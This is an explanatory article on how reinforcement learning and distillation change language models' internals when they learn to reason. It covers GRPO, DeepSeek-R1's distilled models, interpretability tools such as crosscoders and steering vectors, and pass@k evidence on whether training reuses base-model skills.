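# What changes inside a language model when it learns to reason: reinforcement learning and distillation compared

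## How reasoning models are made, and the tools for looking inside them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, often thousands of words, before it answers. This text usually contains false starts, checks and changes of plan. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. It also published the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how a network behaves, so researchers outside the company could now look inside a reasoning model.

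Every reasoning model starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. A base model can solve some mathematics problems, but few of the hard ones. One DeepSeek network scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, at the start of its further training and 77.9% at the end. Researchers disagree about whether this training gave the network new operations or taught it to make better use of those it already had.

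Two kinds of training can turn a base model into a reasoning model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model answers questions whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In distillation, the model learns to predict, token by token, reasoning already written by a stronger model, called the teacher. Both methods produce models that write out long reasoning and often interrupt it with "Wait". But the training signals are so different that the models may not match internally.

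### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's RL algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out in full. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

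$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training then shifts the weights to make the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If six of the eight answers are correct, each correct one gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so a correct answer counts for more when the model rarely gets the question right. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, drop such groups from the training batch.

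Each answer gets a single advantage, which applies equally to all its tokens. If a correct solution contains a useful check and a pointless digression, training strengthens both equally. A difference between them emerges only over many answers, because a habit tends to become more common when answers that contain it are right more often than the others in their group.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can push. Write $\rho$ for the probability of a token under the updated weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote the answer. Training maximises

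$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ inside a fixed range. He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, who train small models with a deliberately plain version of GRPO, set that range at 0.8 to 1.28. If a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.10, the batch stops raising it once it reaches 0.128. For a token in a wrong answer, the push downwards stops at 0.08.

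The full objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The JustRL and Skywork teams left the penalty out. So in much of this work, no explicit term keeps the model near its starting point, even where researchers find that it stayed close.

### R1-Zero and R1

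DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without showing it examples of good reasoning. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. The reward gave equal weight to correct final answers and to keeping the working inside the prescribed tags.

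Its answers still grew longer. Guo and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent over the run. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, then spiked after step 8,000. They interpret this as the model developing reflection in stages, which may be right. But they also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so some of the spike may just be due to longer answers.

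R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek used a longer process to build R1. The team first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran RL with an extra reward for sticking to one language. They used the resulting checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through the process) to write a large number of solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on those. They then ran a second round of RL for 1,700 steps, and in the last 400 they added rewards from models that score helpfulness and harmlessness. Because the process used both RL and training on examples twice, the differences between R1 and its base model can't be credited to RL alone.

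### How DeepSeek made the distilled models

The distilled models come out of the middle of that pipeline. The collected solutions amounted to about 600,000 reasoning samples, mostly mathematics and code, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. The company then took six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, made by Alibaba and Meta, and trained each on the whole set for two or three passes. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the loss is the usual one for predicting text:

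$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the teacher's text. If the teacher wrote "Wait" where the student assigns that token a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6 to the loss. Once the student assigns it 0.5, it adds only 0.7. Training pushes up the probability of every token the teacher wrote, whether or not it contributed to the right answer. The student is not trained on the teacher's failures, because DeepSeek filtered them out. RL has no target text. At each step it can only strengthen or weaken what the model has just written, so it cannot reinforce a behaviour the model never produces.

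The reasoning samples came from the checkpoint after the first round of RL, so the students learned from an earlier version of R1 than the one DeepSeek released. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the data in the same way. DeepSeek did not apply RL to the students because it wanted to show what distillation could do by itself, although the team expected RL to improve them further.

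Guo and colleagues also ran RL directly on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The distilled model built on the same Qwen network scored 72.6% and cost far less to train. That gap helps explain why companies have mostly preferred distillation for small models. Small models are also the ones that academic groups can afford to study in detail, so much of the evidence about how reasoning models work internally comes from distilled ones.

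### Which models to compare

To find out what training changed, researchers compare a model before and after. The simplest comparison is between a distilled model and the model it started from. To study RL alone, researchers usually use Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of four models that Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained directly from Qwen2.5 base models, with no SFT and a reward of 1 or 0. They used PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. In PPO, a second network predicts the expected reward at each token. With their settings, a token's advantage comes from subtracting that prediction from the final reward, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

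Other groups have run RL on distilled models. In their DeepScaleR post, Luo, Tan and colleagues report raising the smallest distilled Qwen model's AIME 2024 score from 28.8% to 43.1% by training it on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The JustRL team started from the same model and reached 52.6%. The Skywork team applied RL to the 7- and 32-billion-weight distilled models, and the larger one reached 82.2%, higher than R1.

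| Before | After | Training in between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill models of the same sizes | SFT on about 800,000 samples, no RL | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (not a base model) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | The same | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 base models, 0.5B to 32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL only (PPO) | Hu and colleagues |
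| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL on mathematics, after distillation | Luo and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | RL on mathematics (GRPO), after distillation | He, Qu and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B | Skywork-OR1-7B and 32B | RL on mathematics and code (modified GRPO), after distillation | He, Liu and colleagues |

A distilled model on its own can't show what RL does, because RL never updated its weights. RL trained the teacher, a different and much larger network. The student learned from the teacher's text, and might have learned to produce that text through internal mechanisms the teacher never used. A backtracking feature in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B therefore shows what imitating a reasoning model builds or reuses in a Qwen network. Papers that describe their subject simply as "reasoning models" often omit this distinction.

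Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing three models of the same size: an ordinary instruction-trained Qwen model with 14 billion weights, a distilled model, and a version of the distilled model further trained with RL. They asked each model how confident it was in its AIME answers. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.76 for the ordinary model, 0.34 for the distilled one and 0.22 for the one with added RL. The drop from 0.34 to 0.22 is due to RL. The larger drop, from 0.76 to 0.34, is harder to attribute because the instruction-trained and distilled models were trained separately from the same base model. Like all pairs that add RL to a distilled model, this one starts with a model that already writes long chains of thought, so it can't show how RL would produce them from scratch.

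Even a base model may have been trained on other models' output. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a control, they ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before any reasoning model's chains of thought had appeared on the web. The RL-trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. RL can therefore produce a gain without leaked chains of thought, though this gain is small compared with those of later models.

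Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison of the two routes in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They study nine pairs: four with Open-Reasoner-Zero models, four with distilled models, and one with QwQ-32B, a Qwen model trained with SFT and then RL.

### Steering vectors and probes

Inside a language model, each token position carries a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the list is 1,536 numbers long. Its values at a given moment are the model's activations. Most of the tools below rely on the working assumption that a concept or behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, though this has some known exceptions. A feature is a direction that represents something a person can describe.

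A steering vector is the most direct use of the idea. Take activations from text that shows some behaviour ($D_+$) and from text that doesn't ($D_-$), average each set, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+}\mathbf{a}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-}\mathbf{a}(p)$$

If activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) where a model abandons a line of reasoning and (1, 1) elsewhere, the vector would be the difference, (2, 0). Adding it to the residual stream while the model writes should make the model backtrack more, and subtracting it should make it backtrack less.

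Some of the same researchers had tried this in an earlier paper. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had GPT-4o label behaviours in chains of thought that distilled models wrote for 500 tasks. They averaged over the labelled tokens and the token just before them, so as to catch the moment at which the behaviour begins, and subtracted the average over all the text. That gave one candidate vector per layer. To choose among layers they used attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how much the next-token prediction would change if one added the vector there:

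$$\Delta L \approx \mathbf{u}^{T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{a}}$$

The chosen vectors raised and lowered the amount of backtracking. But a difference of averages picks up everything that differs between the two sets, so if nearly all the backtracking passages begin with "Wait", the vector may reflect the word as much as the backtracking itself.

A probe only reads. It is a small classifier that researchers fit to predict some fact from an activation, usually in the form

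$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One might record the activation at the end of each intermediate result in a thousand solutions, mark each result right or wrong, and fit $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. If a new result then gives $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b = 2$, the probe puts the chance that it is right at 0.88. A probe that predicts well on new examples is evidence that the information is there in the activations. The network may still make no use of it.

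### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

For both steering vectors and probes, somebody has to choose the behaviour in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that proposes features without being told what to look for. It rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

$$\text{SAE}(x) = W_{dec}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x)$$

The encoder $W_{enc}$ computes a score for every feature, ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and the decoder $W_{dec}$ adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its remaining score. Training minimises the error $\|\text{SAE}(x) - x\|^2$ plus a penalty that grows with the number or size of the active scores. In a hypothetical example, an SAE might rebuild the activation at the word "Wait" as 4 times a "second thoughts" direction plus 1.5 times a "geometry problem" direction, with every other score at zero.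 A person or another language model names each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active.

Researchers choose how many features an SAE learns. In the nine-pair study, Venhoff and colleagues average activations over whole sentences and use a dictionary of only 5 to 50 features, because they want broad categories such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Small dictionaries are also more consistent across training runs. SAEs that start from different random numbers can learn different features, and large ones reportedly share only about 30% of them. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained one of their small SAEs five times, 93% of the features matched on average.

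Comparing two models takes one more step, since feature 12 in one model's SAE has no particular relation to feature 12 in another's. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that takes in the activations of both models at once and gives each feature a single score for the pair. With $A$ for the base model and $B$ for the reasoning model:

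$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{A}\,a^{A} + W_{enc}^{B}\,a^{B} + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{a}^{A} = W_{dec}^{A}\,f + b_{dec}^{A}, \qquad \hat{a}^{B} = W_{dec}^{B}\,f + b_{dec}^{B}$$

The two models share the scores $f$ but keep separate decoders, so every feature has one direction in each model. If a feature helps to rebuild only the reasoning model's activations, training shrinks its direction in the base model towards zero. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, turn this into a number, the normalized relative norm (NRN). For feature $k$ it comes to

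$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\|W_{dec,k}^{B}\|_1}{\|W_{dec,k}^{A}\|_1 + \|W_{dec,k}^{B}\|_1}$$

A feature of size 1 in the base model and size 3 in the reasoning model has an NRN of 0.75. An NRN of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, while values near 1 mean it is specific to the reasoning model and values near 0 mean it is specific to the base model. Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on three pairs of distilled and base models. Half of the training text was reasoning text from R1 and half was general text. Most features had an NRN near 0.5.

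Crosscoders can also compare more than two models, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies them to successive snapshots of a model during pretraining. Features at the extremes of the scale are exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to be hard to interpret, because they are active on a large share of tokens and respond to several unrelated things. This weakens claims about new mechanisms, which depend on these features. NRN also measures only how large a direction is in each model's half of the dictionary, which is weak evidence that either model uses it.

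### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out a task. The parts may be features, neurons or attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The standard example is the induction circuit, a pair of heads that copies earlier text. When a text that has mentioned Ada Lovelace reaches "Ada" again, the first head has already recorded, at "Lovelace", that the previous token was "Ada". The second head uses that record to find "Lovelace" and make it the likely next word. Finding a circuit takes much more work than finding a feature, but a circuit explains how a behaviour comes about, while a feature only shows that it is happening.

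Ablation, the usual test of whether part of a model matters, means switching that part off and measuring how the output changes. For a feature with score $f_k$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_k$, this means replacing the activation $\mathbf{a}$ with $\mathbf{a} - f_k\,\mathbf{d}_k$. The change is often measured in a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If the logit of "Wait" falls by 2, its odds against any token whose logit is unchanged fall by a factor of $e^2$, about seven. Baek and Tegmark used this method to remove the features that fired most often on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" and had an NRN above 0.5. The logits of those words dropped in the distilled models but barely changed in the base models. A large drop doesn't always prove that a feature has a specific role, because removing part of a network puts it in a state that did not occur in training,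 and it may fail for that reason alone.

### Three views of what training does

Researchers using these tools have arrived at three views. One is that the base model already has the features and operations that reasoning needs, and training teaches it when to use them. Another is that training builds features and attention heads that the base model lacked. Venhoff and colleagues defend a third view in the nine-pair study, that the effect depends on the training method. They argue that RL mostly teaches the model when to use operations it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

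Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to "have" an operation. Using crosscoders, Baek and Tegmark found base-model features that were active on reasoning text, but they could not use them to make the base model correct itself. They concluded that such features probably track only the word "wait". Someone who favours reuse can reply that a direction may go unused in the base model until training connects it to something. Whether that counts as reuse or new machinery is partly a matter of definition, but steering and ablation can test whether the later behaviour depends on the old direction.

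The other dispute is over what a failed reconstruction means. Venhoff and colleagues add steering vectors to a base model and measure how much of the reasoning model's accuracy this recovers. If it recovers little, the base model may lack the necessary operation, or a few fixed vectors may be too crude to trigger it.

The third view also requires the two families of models to be comparable, and mostly they aren't. The distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights started from Qwen2.5-Math, while the Open-Reasoner-Zero models started from plain Qwen2.5. Both families start from the same network only at 32 billion weights, and even then DeepSeek's initial learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was sixty times Hu and colleagues'. A difference between the two finished models could therefore come from the kind of training signal or from the learning rate.

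## The case that training reuses what the base model already has

If training mostly reuses what the base model already has, three things should be true. The base model should contain directions that the reasoning model later uses. A small change to the weights should be enough to produce long, successful reasoning. And given enough attempts, the base model should solve most of the problems that the reasoning model solves. Researchers have found support for all three, although the evidence for the third has become much more mixed since 2025.

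### A backtracking direction in base Llama

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates where backtracking comes from in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model generated reasoning for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the model backtracked. The researchers then ran this text through both the distilled and base models and recorded each model's residual stream.

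They computed steering vectors from these activations as Venhoff and colleagues had in their earlier steering study, but averaged over tokens earlier in the text, 13 to 8 positions before each backtracking event. This window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence, before any sign of a change of plan, so the average is less likely to pick up the word "Wait" itself. They also tried other positions and all 32 layers. Vectors from this earlier window steered better than vectors from the event itself, and layer 10 worked best.

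The two vectors, one from each model, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would almost always score within 0.05 of zero. Some similarity was expected because the distilled model started from the base model's weights, but the steering results don't follow from that. Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as adding the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength tested.

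Meta released Llama-3.1-8B in July 2024, before any reasoning model was available, so chains of thought leaked into its training data can't explain the direction. But the researchers computed the direction from the base model's activations as it read the distilled model's reasoning, not as it wrote its own. The experiment therefore shows that when base Llama processes such text, it represents something that distinguishes the passages just before a change of plan from the rest. Pretraining could plausibly produce that, because people also hesitate in writing before they correct themselves.

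To check whether any disturbance would make the distilled model backtrack, Ward and colleagues compared their vector with five alternatives: the model's mean activation, random noise, a scaled-up copy of the current activation, and vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of them. Noise also made the model backtrack more while leaving the text coherent, and the researchers do not know why. So part of the vector's effect may come from disturbance in general, but probably not all of it, since the vector had a clearly larger effect than noise.

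The vector might also do nothing more than promote the word "Wait". The test for this uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts the model's final activations into a logit for every token. Multiplying a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ by this matrix shows which tokens it would promote if it reached the output unchanged. The researchers averaged the result over the set $B$ of tokens containing "wait" or "but":

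$$s(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}(W_U\mathbf{v})_t$$

This score was not significantly positive for the base model's layer-10 vector. Vectors from later layers did promote the words directly, but they were worse at causing backtracking. The layer-10 vector must therefore act through later layers, and Ward and colleagues conjecture that it represents something more abstract than backtracking. Confidence in the answer is one candidate. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) changed the probability of backtracking in three reasoning models by steering along a direction for this confidence.

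Ward and colleagues counted keywords to detect backtracking, which is a rough measure. When they read the flagged sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking in unsteered text, but only 48% at the highest steering strength in that comparison. Some of the increase under steering is therefore extra "waits" with no change of plan. Work on other backtracking features has the same problem.

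The direction is also an unreliable sign of backtracking. It is active on many unrelated tokens, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks when it is absent. The researchers suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger the behaviour, which would explain why steering needs at least moderate strength. They studied only one pair of models, and the training was distillation, so their result is not direct evidence about RL. It does mean that distillation reuses at least one direction from the base model, which counts against the view that distillation only adds things the base model lacked.

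### How small a change is enough

A direction in the base model would matter less if training had to rebuild most of the network around it. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tested how much training has to change by restricting it severely. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, called an adapter. The rank of the addition is the number of independent directions it can write to. At rank 1, the smallest possible, it consists of one vector $\mathbf{a}$ that reads from the input and one vector $\mathbf{b}$ that writes to the output:

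$$(W + \mathbf{b}\mathbf{a}^{T})\,\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{x} + (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}$$

If $\mathbf{a}$ is (1, 0), $\mathbf{b}$ is (0, 2) and the input $\mathbf{x}$ is (3, 5), then $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 3 and the adapter adds (0, 6) to the original matrix's output. Whatever the input, the adapter can only add a multiple of $\mathbf{b}$. A 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix has about 26 million entries, while its rank-1 adapter has 10,240.

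The researchers added an adapter to each of seven matrices in every one of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's 64 layers, for 448 adapters in all. Together, the adapters add less than 0.03% to the model's parameter count. The researchers trained them on 1,000 reasoning traces from R1. For comparison, they also trained all the weights in a copy of the model. In the table, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

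| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 adapters | All weights trained | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

On the AIME, which has 30 problems, the adapters fell three problems short of full training.

A rank-1 adapter is also easy to inspect, because it produces a single number, $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, at each token. One adapter responds to "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another to single-letter variables and exponents, and another to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. A language model rated 22% of the adapters as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons. Ward, Riechers and Shai then trained an SAE on the outputs of all 448 adapters together. This produced roughly 2,000 features,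 of which 62% had one clear meaning. Many concern mathematical operators, numbers and formatting, and some, such as one for "Hmm", mark turns in the reasoning.

Ablation showed that most of the gain comes from the adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. The model still beat the original without the attention adapters, but without the MLP adapters it did badly and fell below the original on one of the three benchmarks. This suggests that the gain depends more on changes to how the model processes each token than on new ways of moving information between tokens.

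It is reasonable to argue that 448 such additions leave little room for new machinery, so the frozen weights must be doing the algebra. But the adapters, though only 0.03% of the model's size, contain about 8 million parameters, and an adapter in layer 40 can use the output of one in layer 10, so together they could in principle form a new circuit. The experiment also can't show that a rank-1 change would turn a plain base model into a reasoning model, because it started from an instruction-trained model that had already learned to write out solutions and could solve 83% of MATH500.

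The target score was also modest. The model reached 60.0% on the AIME when all its weights were trained on the 1,000 traces, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on about 800 times as many samples, reached 72.6%. Ward, Riechers and Shai think larger datasets probably produce circuits their models lack. They also tried steering with the adapter directions, but the results were inconclusive. Noticeable effects took more than 50 times the normal activation, and at that strength the model mostly started writing "Wait". They imposed the rank themselves, so the result does not show what rank unrestricted training, or RL, would produce.

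### Whether the base model could already solve the problems

The behavioural argument for reuse rests on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RL, the model solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. On a single attempt, the base model averages 5% and the RL model 45%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both (99.4% for each), while the RL model will still solve only one. The base model's average score overtakes the RL model's at 14 attempts. A single-attempt score would make RL look like a large gain in ability, although the model can now solve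 fewer problems than before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with RL-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Code and visual reasoning gave similar curves. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

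A base model that guesses often enough will sometimes get the right answer by luck. To test for this, Yue and colleagues took the GSM8K problems (grade-school mathematics) that the base model solved less than 5% of the time and read every chain of thought that had led to a correct answer. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one chain was valid. The same was true for five of the six AIME problems they could judge clearly. Luck therefore explains little of the base model's score on the problems they checked.

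They also found that the base model solved nearly all the AIME problems the RL model solved. To see whether the RL model's solutions were new, they measured the probability the base model assigns to them, and found it was as high as for the base model's own more typical answers. This is the most direct evidence that RL selects from existing solutions, but it is limited to 16 answers to each of two problems.

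In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the crossover. They sampled 256 answers per problem, grouped answers with similar wording and counted the groups. RL sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, which raises single-attempt accuracy, but it also reduced the number of distinct correct ones. SFT on a teacher's reasoning added correct solutions and left most of the wrong ones in place. Their grouping relies on overlapping strings of characters, so two groups may contain the same method in different words. Still, the loss of variety fits the curves that Yue and colleagues observed, though it doesn't fully explain them, because the base model stayed ahead even when the RL model's sampling was made equally random.

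Unlike the RL-trained models, the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that it learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher. The behavioural evidence for reuse therefore covers only RL. But the comparison may favour the distilled model, because it backtracks and can try several solutions within one attempt. A distilled model could also learn new solution methods while reusing internal parts of its base model. The distilled Llama model, for example, could have learned from R1 when to change its plan while still using a direction from its base model to do it.

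The ceiling for RL also depends on training without a teacher. The problems that would extend a model's reach give RL no signal, because every attempt at them fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, confirmed that plain RL barely changes pass@256, with an average change of −0.5 points across five starting models. They then ran three rounds of training, each starting with teacher solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit and continuing with RL. These few dozen examples gave RL correct attempts to reinforce, and pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models.

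### When reinforcement learning combines old skills into new ones

Yue and colleagues used RL models trained largely on standard mathematics problems, many of which a base model can already solve in a few attempts. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that such problems provide little incentive to learn anything new. Averaging results over easy and hard problems can therefore hide real learning on the hard ones.

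Their own experiment used skills that no base model could have. They invented 25 functions that transform a string of text, gave them meaningless names such as func_16, and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each one does. Then they ran RL on problems that apply one function to the result of another, with the definitions hidden. They tested the model on combinations of functions that had not appeared in the RL problems. Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although RL had used only chains of two. RL on single functions produced almost no gain on longer chains.

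After rejection fine-tuning (SFT on the model's own correct answers) on the same two-function problems, the model never got above 2.6% on chains of three. Training on correct answers alone was therefore not enough. RL also makes wrong answers less likely, which may partly explain the difference.

Other controlled experiments disagree about how much the model must know beforehand. In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman taught a small Qwen model arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. Some copies learned to work forwards from the start of a calculation, some learned to work backwards from the result, and some learned both methods but used them at random. RL raised the accuracy of the model that knew both methods from 47.0% to 95.7% on harder problems, largely by teaching it which method suits which problem. Models that knew only one method stopped improving at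 51% or 58%, and none invented the other. RL on problems with three to five linked parts helped only if earlier SFT had included two-part examples.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this last result conflicts with Yuan and colleagues'. Starting difficulty may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began RL with chains of two, which their model already solved some of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three to five parts, where a model that had never seen a linked problem may have failed almost every attempt and received no signal.

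Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used pass@k to test when RL's advantage persists over many attempts. They asked a small Qwen model questions about fictional people that required combining memorised facts with facts in the prompt. When SFT had taught recall and reading from the prompt separately, the RL model was still ahead of its starting model after 512 attempts. When SFT had taught the combined questions directly, the starting model caught up by 32 attempts. RL therefore gave a lasting advantage only when the model had the separate skills but had not yet learned to combine them.

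Results on ordinary mathematics also depend on what RL trains on. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two skills separately through RL usually failed on problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most cases that required a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports much better transfer when the training problems are linked in pairs. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-weight model reached 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on the same problems unlinked, and a 30-billion-weight model reached 78.4% instead of 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested RL on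 Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and found that the skills learned carried over to larger puzzles and to expressions with structures that training had not included.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the best evidence that RL can take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining. The researchers pretrained a small network from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. In RL, the network had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens on hard strings. The network learned to merge rules, for example by combining "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a" into the single step "bae becomes a". At the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024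 attempts each, while the RL-trained network could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

They repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the RL model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts. The RL model also applied one simplification that neither the examples nor the training problems had required, and got it right on seven of nine circuits. This result is hard to explain if RL only reshuffled complete solutions the model already had.

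Pretraining mattered even here. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often the pretraining text contained several string-shortening steps in a row. When these sequences were rare, RL never reliably found the merged rules. Adding more shortening steps did not help if they were scattered. The researchers conclude that RL builds procedures from components the base model supplies.

### What "reuse" means when the behaviour is missing

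Both sides can be right about the same model if we distinguish ingredients from procedures. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. It will produce the whole solution about once in 100,000 attempts, so pass@1024 will almost always record a failure. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will produce the whole solution 59% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but for practical purposes it couldn't complete the solution. Pass@k counts only complete solutions, so it can't show whether the base model had the individual steps.

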